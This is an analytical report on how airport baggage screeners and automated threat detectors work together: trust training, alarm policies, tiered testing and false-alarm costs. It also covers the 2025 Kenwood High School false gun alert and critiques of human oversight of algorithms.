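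The participants' d′ fell from 2.0 to about 1.35 while the advice was poor and returned to 2.0 when the advice improved. Peters and Scharlau had expected it to end up higher than before the poor phase, because participants would have learned to reject wrong advice. Trust fell once accuracy had dropped below 75% and stayed low after the advice improved, but participants went on using the advice much as before. Someone who judged this kind of training only by a trust questionnaire would therefore wrongly conclude that it had worked.

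Participants in these experiments were not told which advice was wrong, so they could notice an error only if they already knew the answer. Training could do better by revealing each failure. For example, after a screener clears an unmarked practice image, the training could show the bomb that both the screener and the detector missed. No one knows whether this makes people search unmarked bags more carefully months later, so the airport would have to measure it with projected bombs that the detector misses.

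If trainees mainly see the detector miss easy targets, they may come to distrust it on hard ones, where they need it most. The practice set should include the kinds of errors the detector actually makes, such as missing bombs in electronic devices, and enough correct alarms on targets the trainee overlooked.

### Warnings to be sceptical

It is easier to tell people to be careful, as chatbot makers do with notices that answers may be wrong. Peters and Scharlau tested such an instruction in the same experiments. They told two groups that the AI system was very good, that it made some errors, and that participants should use its classifications. They also told one of the groups that errors might be obvious to a human, that intuition was a useful guide to the less obvious ones, and that participants should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the advice.

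| | Neutral instruction | Sceptical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in d′ over working alone | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Correct advice accepted | 85.9% | 85.1% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 46.0% | 44.2% |

Peters and Scharlau conclude that the sceptical instruction worsened performance, which is a stronger claim than their figures support. The overall difference in d′ is tiny, and the acceptance rates favour the view that the instruction changed nothing. The only clear difference was that the sceptical group gained slightly less from correct advice, by 0.13 in d′. It didn't lose reliably less from wrong advice. One of the four experiments showed a benefit, and the others showed no effect or a slight loss.

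A general warning applies equally to good and bad advice. Unless people can tell the two apart, more scepticism makes them follow less of both, which is harmful when nine pieces of advice in ten are right. The claim about intuition could also mislead people who have no useful intuitions about abstract shapes, or about explosives in an X-ray image. Peters and Scharlau cite another experiment in which disclaimers did reduce over-reliance, and suggest that showing the disclaimer throughout may have made the difference. A specific warning, such as "This detector often misses bombs in laptops", would probably be even more useful, because the screener would know where to look.

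### Alarms that adapt to the operator

The amount of help an operator needs may vary between people and over a shift, so one option is to let operators choose it. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, participants could switch the aid at any time between no help, a frame around the whole bag, and a frame around the suspicious object. The aid helped novices but not certified screeners, although both groups used the settings in similar ways. Since nobody worked with a fixed setting, the experiment doesn't show whether having the choice helped.

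People are often poor judges of their own performance, so another option is to adjust the alarm automatically. Zhou and Liao (2022), in *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support*, propose lowering a detector's threshold when an operator's brain signals suggest that they are failing to recognise hazards. They used 32 scalp electrodes to record the brain signals of 70 construction workers as they judged whether the building sites in 120 photographs were safe. They then sorted the workers by accuracy into high, medium and low performers, and trained an image-recognition network to predict each worker's group from the signals. The network was right 66% to 70% of the time, depending on the type of hazard, compared with 33% for guessing among three equal groups.

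Despite the paper's title, the participants were not security staff. Zhou and Liao analysed the recordings afterwards and did not build or test an adaptive alarm. They also do not say whether they kept each participant's recordings together when they split the data into parts for training and checking the network. If the same participant's signals appeared in both parts, the network may have learned to recognise individuals instead of signs of poor performance.

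A more basic problem is that the network sorted workers by their overall accuracy, and an airport can already identify its weaker screeners from projected threats. Recording brain signals would be worthwhile only if it showed when a usually good screener was performing badly for a few minutes, which this experiment did not test.

Even a system that detects when screeners are in a poor state would have a base-rate problem. Suppose screeners are in such a state 5% of the time, and the system flags 70% of those periods and 15% of normal ones. Only about one flag in five would be correct. The other four would lower the alarm threshold for a screener who was working normally, adding needless false alarms.

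Before using such an alarm, a buyer would need evidence that it works on people whose signals the network has never seen, that it detects changes within a shift, and that screeners find more targets with it than with a fixed alarm when both give the same number of false alarms. Operators would also have to know when the threshold moved, because in Knocton and colleagues' study, the responses of participants who weren't told about the detector's setting drifted with it. Lowering the threshold for struggling operators could give the most false alarms to the people least able to tell them from real ones.

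Simpler signals may be enough. Zhou and Liao cite a 2009 experiment by Parasuraman, Cosenzo and de Visser that switched on automatic target recognition based on how well participants noticed changes on a display. Participants who received the aid this way had a lower workload and understood the situation better than those who worked without it or had it all the time. A checkpoint could use recent results on projected threats in the same way, although these results arrive too slowly to catch a lapse of a few minutes.

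### Matching remedies to failures

The choice of remedy should follow from the measured failure and from what operators are able to check.

| Remedy | Failure it treats | Conditions that favour it | What it can worsen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood alarm | Disuse after many false alarms | Operators have other tasks, and top-grade alarms are true often enough to be credible | Neglect of targets that get only a warning; confusion between grades |
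| Disclosure of how often alarms and silence are right | Disuse or misuse caused by false beliefs about the detector | The threshold changes, or errors differ between types of object | Compliance, if almost every alarm is false |
| Feedback after each decision | Disuse of a detector better than the operator | Operators can also learn the truth about cases they clear | Compliance, if nearly all the feedback reports false alarms |
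| Practice on cases where the detector fails | Complacency | Trainers reveal each failure and later test unmarked cases; evidence is still weak | Trust on hard targets, if the failures shown are mostly easy ones |
| General instruction to be sceptical | Misuse | None established; a warning about a specific weakness is more promising | Use of correct advice |
| Support level chosen by the operator | Missed targets among novices | Operators are still learning the task | Detection, if overconfident operators switch off help they need |
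| Threshold that adapts to the operator | Missed targets during lapses | Reliable signs of a lapse exist, and operators know when the threshold moves | Cry-wolf effect among the weakest operators |

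## Deciding which alarms an operator may dismiss

If screeners keep dismissing true alarms regardless of what the alarms show, an airport can take the decision away from them. On-screen alarm resolution lets the screener dismiss an alarm after looking at the X-ray image. Automated decision sends every bag the detector marks to secondary search, though the screener can still stop an unmarked bag.

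Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, compared these two policies and screening without a detector among screeners at two international airports. Experienced screeners were already good at finding complete bombs, so the detector improved only their detection of bare explosives. Screeners with less than a year in the job found substantially more of both with its help. Experience may not be the only reason for this difference, because the screeners at the two airports also differed in their familiarity with automated aids.

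Automated decision gave the best detection of the three arrangements. It also led to slightly more needless searches, though the researchers thought an airport could accept the increase.

### The trade for electronics left in bags

The 2022 experiment by Huegli and colleagues, in which every bomb was inside an electronic device, gives enough figures to estimate what an airport would gain and pay. When devices stayed in bags, the detector marked 75% of the bombs, and screeners accepted 46% of those alarms. They also found 18% of the bombs it missed. Together they found

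0.75 × 0.46 + 0.25 × 0.18 = 0.39

If every marked bag had been searched, the 0.46 would have risen to 1 and the total to 0.80. The detector also marked 10.1% of harmless images. Screeners stopped 8% of those and 3% of the unmarked harmless images, so the share of harmless bags searched would have risen from 3.5% to 13%. The table also shows the same calculation for devices in separate trays.

| | Bombs found | Harmless images stopped |
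|---|---|---|
| Devices in trays, screeners may dismiss alarms | 54% | 9% |
| Devices in trays, every alarm searched | 85% | 18% |
| Devices in bags, screeners may dismiss alarms | 39% | 3.5% |
| Devices in bags, every alarm searched | 80% | 13% |

Huegli and colleagues recommend the last option, which also lets passengers leave their laptops in their bags. If one bag in 10,000 contained such a bomb, this option would find about 40 more bombs per million bags than the third option, but it would also require 93,000 more needless searches, or about 2,300 for each additional bomb.

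The calculation assumes that screeners would treat unmarked bags as they did before, but a screener who has no say over marked bags may conclude that finding explosives is now the machine's job. The assumption hardly matters for this detector, because screeners found so few of the unmarked bombs anyway. Even if they had stopped looking for bombs altogether, the detector alone would have found 75%, nearly twice the 39% that screeners and detector found together. The assumption matters much more for bombs that screeners can recognise, because they find most of the ones the detector misses. An airport can check whether screeners treat unmarked bags differently by projecting images of unmarked bombs into live screening before and after the change.

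The assumption that a search always finds the bomb is less safe. With one bomb in every 10,000 bags, only about one marked bag in 1,350 would contain a bomb, and the officers searching those bags would learn to expect nothing. Automating the decision could move the cry-wolf effect from the officers at the screen to those at the search table, so an airport needs to test its searchers as well.

The mix of bags in the experiment may also make the trade-off look better than it is. Experts placed the detector's frames by hand, marking harmless devices almost as often as devices with bombs. Only 48 of the 336 harmless images contained a device. Searching every bag with a device, without any detector, would have caught all 16 bombs with 48 needless searches, while the detector caught 12 bombs with 34 needless searches. If half of passengers' harmless bags contained a device and a real detector marked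 71% of those bags, as this one did, about 35% of harmless bags would be searched.

### When the searches become unaffordable

No single false-alarm rate makes automated decision unaffordable, because the limit depends on how many searches the staff can carry out. With F for the detector's false-alarm rate and u for the share of unmarked harmless bags that screeners stop,

share of harmless bags searched = F + (1 − F) × u

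share the staff can search = (60 × number of searchers) / (bags per hour × minutes per search)

Suppose a lane handles 200 bags an hour and a search takes three minutes. One searcher can search 20 bags an hour, or 10% of the total. If screeners stop 3% of unmarked bags, the detector's false-alarm rate can't exceed about 7%. With two searchers, the limit is about 17%. The practical limits are lower, because alarms come in bunches and a queue builds up well before the searchers are busy every minute.

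According to Huegli and colleagues, detectors good enough for European airports to let passengers leave electronics in their bags have false-alarm rates of 6% to 20%. In this example, one searcher could barely keep up with the alarms at a 6% rate, and a 20% rate would require three searchers. Computed tomography scanners are expected to bring the rate below 5%, which would make automated decision much easier to staff.

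At $10 a search, 2,300 searches cost $23,000, which is very little to spend on stopping a bomb. An airport is therefore likely to run out of searchers long before the searches stop being worth the money. The danger is that it adopts automated decision without hiring more searchers, and the existing ones rush their searches to keep up.

### A second test after the first

A cheaper way to handle the alarms is to have a second machine check them before anyone does a search. In a tiered system, only items that set off the first test go on to the second. In Cazares's example, the cargo scanner raises 90 true alarms and 500 false ones on 10,100 items. A slower, more expensive scanner then examines those 590 items. It flags 88 of the 90 threats and only 25 of the 500 harmless items, so the positive predictive value (PPV) rises from 15% to 78%. Missed threats rise from 10 to 12 out of 100.

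Much of that improvement comes from the base rate, which was 1% at the first scanner but 15% at the second, rather than from the second scanner's quality. If the second scanner had been no better than the first, with a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, the final PPV would still have been 76%, provided the two scanners' errors were independent. But the system would then have missed 19 threats, so the benefit of a better second test is mostly fewer misses.

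Two tiers may not be enough at a checkpoint where targets are rarer. The table shows the results for a million bags, 100 of them with a target, that go through the airport detector, which has a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10, and then through two further tests, each with a hit rate of 0.98 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05.

| | Targets still flagged | Harmless bags still flagged | PPV |
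|---|---|---|---|
| After the first test | 80 | 99,990 | 0.08% |
| After the second | 78 | 5,000 | 1.5% |
| After the third | 77 | 250 | 24% |

Most of the misses occur at the first test, and no later step can correct them. The first test should therefore have a lenient threshold, since its false alarms now lead only to a second scan. Cazares suggests treating the first test's output as a cue to look further instead of a warning of a threat, which also gives operators a more accurate idea of what the output means.

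The false-alarm rates multiply only if the tests' false alarms have unrelated causes. Suppose the second cargo scanner gives false alarms on 5% of ordinary items but on half of the harmless items that the first wrongly flagged, perhaps because both respond to dense organic material. It would then pass on 250 harmless items instead of 25, and the PPV would be 26%. Shared misses, by contrast, reduce the number of threats that the second scanner wrongly clears. If it would miss only threats that the first has already missed, it adds no further misses, although it adds no protection against those threats either. A useful second test therefore clears items that the first wrongly flags. Evaluators have to measure this on items the first test has flagged, because a trial on ordinary items would find only the 5% false-alarm rate.

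On-screen resolution is a tiered system, with the screener as the second test. In the 2022 experiment with devices in bags, this test had a hit rate of 0.46 on marked images and a false-alarm rate of 0.08. It raised the PPV from 26% to 67%, but the screeners dismissed more than half of the bombs the detector had caught. The screener sees the same X-ray image that the detector analysed, whereas swabbing the bag for traces of explosive provides new evidence. A National Academies report on aviation security notes that if a second explosives detector resolves the first one's alarms, the human decision at the first may not be critical.

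### Letting the person and the machine judge separately

Both policies so far show the alarm to the screener before the screener decides. *Beyond AI advice* instead proposes that a person and an AI system each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer is final, and if they disagree, a second person decides.

The researchers tested this by recombining about 41,000 existing judgements by 1,229 people from ten data sets, on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfake videos and fake hotel reviews. None of the data sets came from security screening. In all ten, the method was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The gain came from cases where the AI was right and the first person was wrong. In those cases, people who received the AI's advice changed their answer only 34% of the time, whereas a second person who had not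 seen the advice was right 71% of the time.

The method did worse when the AI was wrong. In those cases, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received the advice and could keep their own first answer. Many of the cases that were hard for the AI seem to have been hard for people too.

For screening, there is a more serious problem, which is that two people can outvote a detector that sees what they can't. Take the screener who stops 69% of targets and 5% of harmless bags, and the detector that marks 80% and 10%. With h for the person's rate and d for the detector's, the share of bags stopped is

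h × d + h × (1 − d) × h + (1 − h) × d × h

If all errors were independent, the three judges would find 82% of targets and stop only 1.2% of harmless bags, and a second screener would have to look at about 14% of bags. But this screener found 95% of the easy targets and only 30% of the hard ones, and a second screener would probably struggle with the same images. If the detector does equally well on both kinds, the three judges would find nearly all of the 60 easy targets but only 17 of the 40 hard ones, for a total of 76. The detector alone would mark 32 of the hard ones. Searching every bag that either the screener or the detector picks out would find 94 targets, but would also mean searching 14.5% of harmless bags.

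The data support this. In a further comparison, where the AI also explained its advice, the separate judgements did worse in 3 of 16 conditions, all of them on hotel reviews, where unaided people were right only 51% of the time. An airport could keep the useful part of the idea by having the screener decide before the frame appears and settling disagreements with a trace test or a search instead of a second person. Where a second person makes sense, that person should be senior. The weakest third of participants gained 17 points over getting AI advice when someone from the strongest third broke the ties, but gained nothing when the second person was as weak as they were.

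### The gun alert at Kenwood High School

Adding people to review alarms also creates hand-overs between them. On the evening of October 20, 2025, police officers with guns drawn handcuffed 16-year-old Taki Allen outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. He had been eating Doritos, and Omnilert software that searches school camera footage for guns had flagged the object in his hand. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the sequence of events.

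| Time | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert | Sent an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a safe schools facilitator with the county police | Reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal | Reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first police officer | Arrived, in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

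The reviewers therefore made the correct decision within two minutes, and the principal set off the police response eleven minutes later. According to the Baltimore Banner, the state's inspector general for education found that fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened it from a text message, paused the video and enlarged the image, and noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the school grounds. The inspector general concluded that zooming in on a phone could make a user overlook the cancellation message.

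The school system says that principals receive these alerts only for awareness, but an alert that shows what looks like a boy with a gun gives any reader a reason to act. An alert was supposed to pass every review before the police came, but any recipient could bypass the reviews by calling the police. If each of fifteen recipients independently has a 1% chance of acting on an alert that reviewers have cancelled, the chance that at least one of them does so is 14%.

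Four students sued in November 2026, claiming that officials had "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools*). Judging by the timeline, the schools did have a protocol and the reviewers followed it, but cancelling the alert did not affect the copies on other people's phones. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that the inspector general also found that the school system loses control of alert notifications once the police are involved.

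The inspector general recommended reconsidering how many people receive alerts, having everyone use the company's app instead of text messages, and training staff twice a year. Cutting the number of recipients looks the most useful of these, because training can't help someone see a message that an enlarged photograph has pushed off the screen. The system could send unreviewed alerts only to the reviewers, and replace an alert's image with the word "cancelled" when they dismiss it. Police dispatchers could ask the reviewers for the alert's current status before sending anyone. With fewer recipients, the system would depend more on the reviewers being at their desks, so it would need a backup for evenings like this one.

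The schools still had good reason to let reviewers dismiss alerts. Omnilert's staff check the software's flags before the schools see them, and Matthews (2026) reports in *What is Omnilalert?* that this step removed 96% of them. Fewer than 1% of the remaining alerts required a call to the police. Out of 10,000 flags, about 400 would reach the schools and fewer than four would reach the police. If every flag led to an automatic police response, armed officers would confront students thousands of times for each real emergency, and a needless armed response is far more dangerous than a needless bag search.

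Reviewing alarms can't help when the software fails to flag a gun. A student injured in the January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville is suing Omnilert, alleging that its software was running but didn't detect the handgun before the gunman opened fire. No court has ruled on that claim.

### Whether the human check is only for show

Some critics say that a human reviewer mainly makes an unreliable machine look acceptable. Ben Green made this case in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveyed 41 policies that call for such oversight. He argued that people can't do what the policies ask of them, so the policies give false reassurance and let agencies and vendors blame the operator when something goes wrong. He wanted agencies to show that the oversight works before they adopt the algorithm.

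The results for screeners give his argument considerable support. In the 2022 experiment with devices in bags, screeners dismissed 54% of true alarms and 92% of false ones, so a dismissal reduced the odds that an alarm was true by only about 40%. If one in 1,350 alarms were true, about one in 2,300 dismissed alarms would be true as well. An airport that calls its screeners a safeguard against the detector's errors would be greatly overstating how much their judgment reduces the risk of dismissing a true alarm. The blame is also a concern because, as Zhou notes, automation leaves fewer operators with more responsibility for harder final decisions.

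Operators catch threats that the detector misses. *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared people and a machine on 33,819 images from one inspection site. People found 339 threats that the machine missed, and the machine found 840 that people missed. Neither hit rate can be calculated without a count of the threats that both missed, but removing the people would have let hundreds of threats through.

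However, those 339 threats are a reason to let people stop bags that the machine clears, not to let them clear bags that the machine stops. An airport can allow only the first, as automated decision does. Green's objection applies mainly to letting people clear bags that the machine stops.

Whether operators should have the power to dismiss an alarm depends on what the image can reveal. The reviewers in Baltimore County could tell that Allen wasn't holding a weapon, but an airport screener often can't tell whether a frame marks an explosive. A buyer can apply Green's demand for evidence by dividing, for each type of alarm, the share of true alarms that operators dismiss by the share of false alarms they dismiss. A result near zero means operators can tell the two apart and should keep the power to dismiss. A result of 1 means they dismiss both at the same rate, which is no better than chance.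 For bombs in electronics, the result was 0.59.
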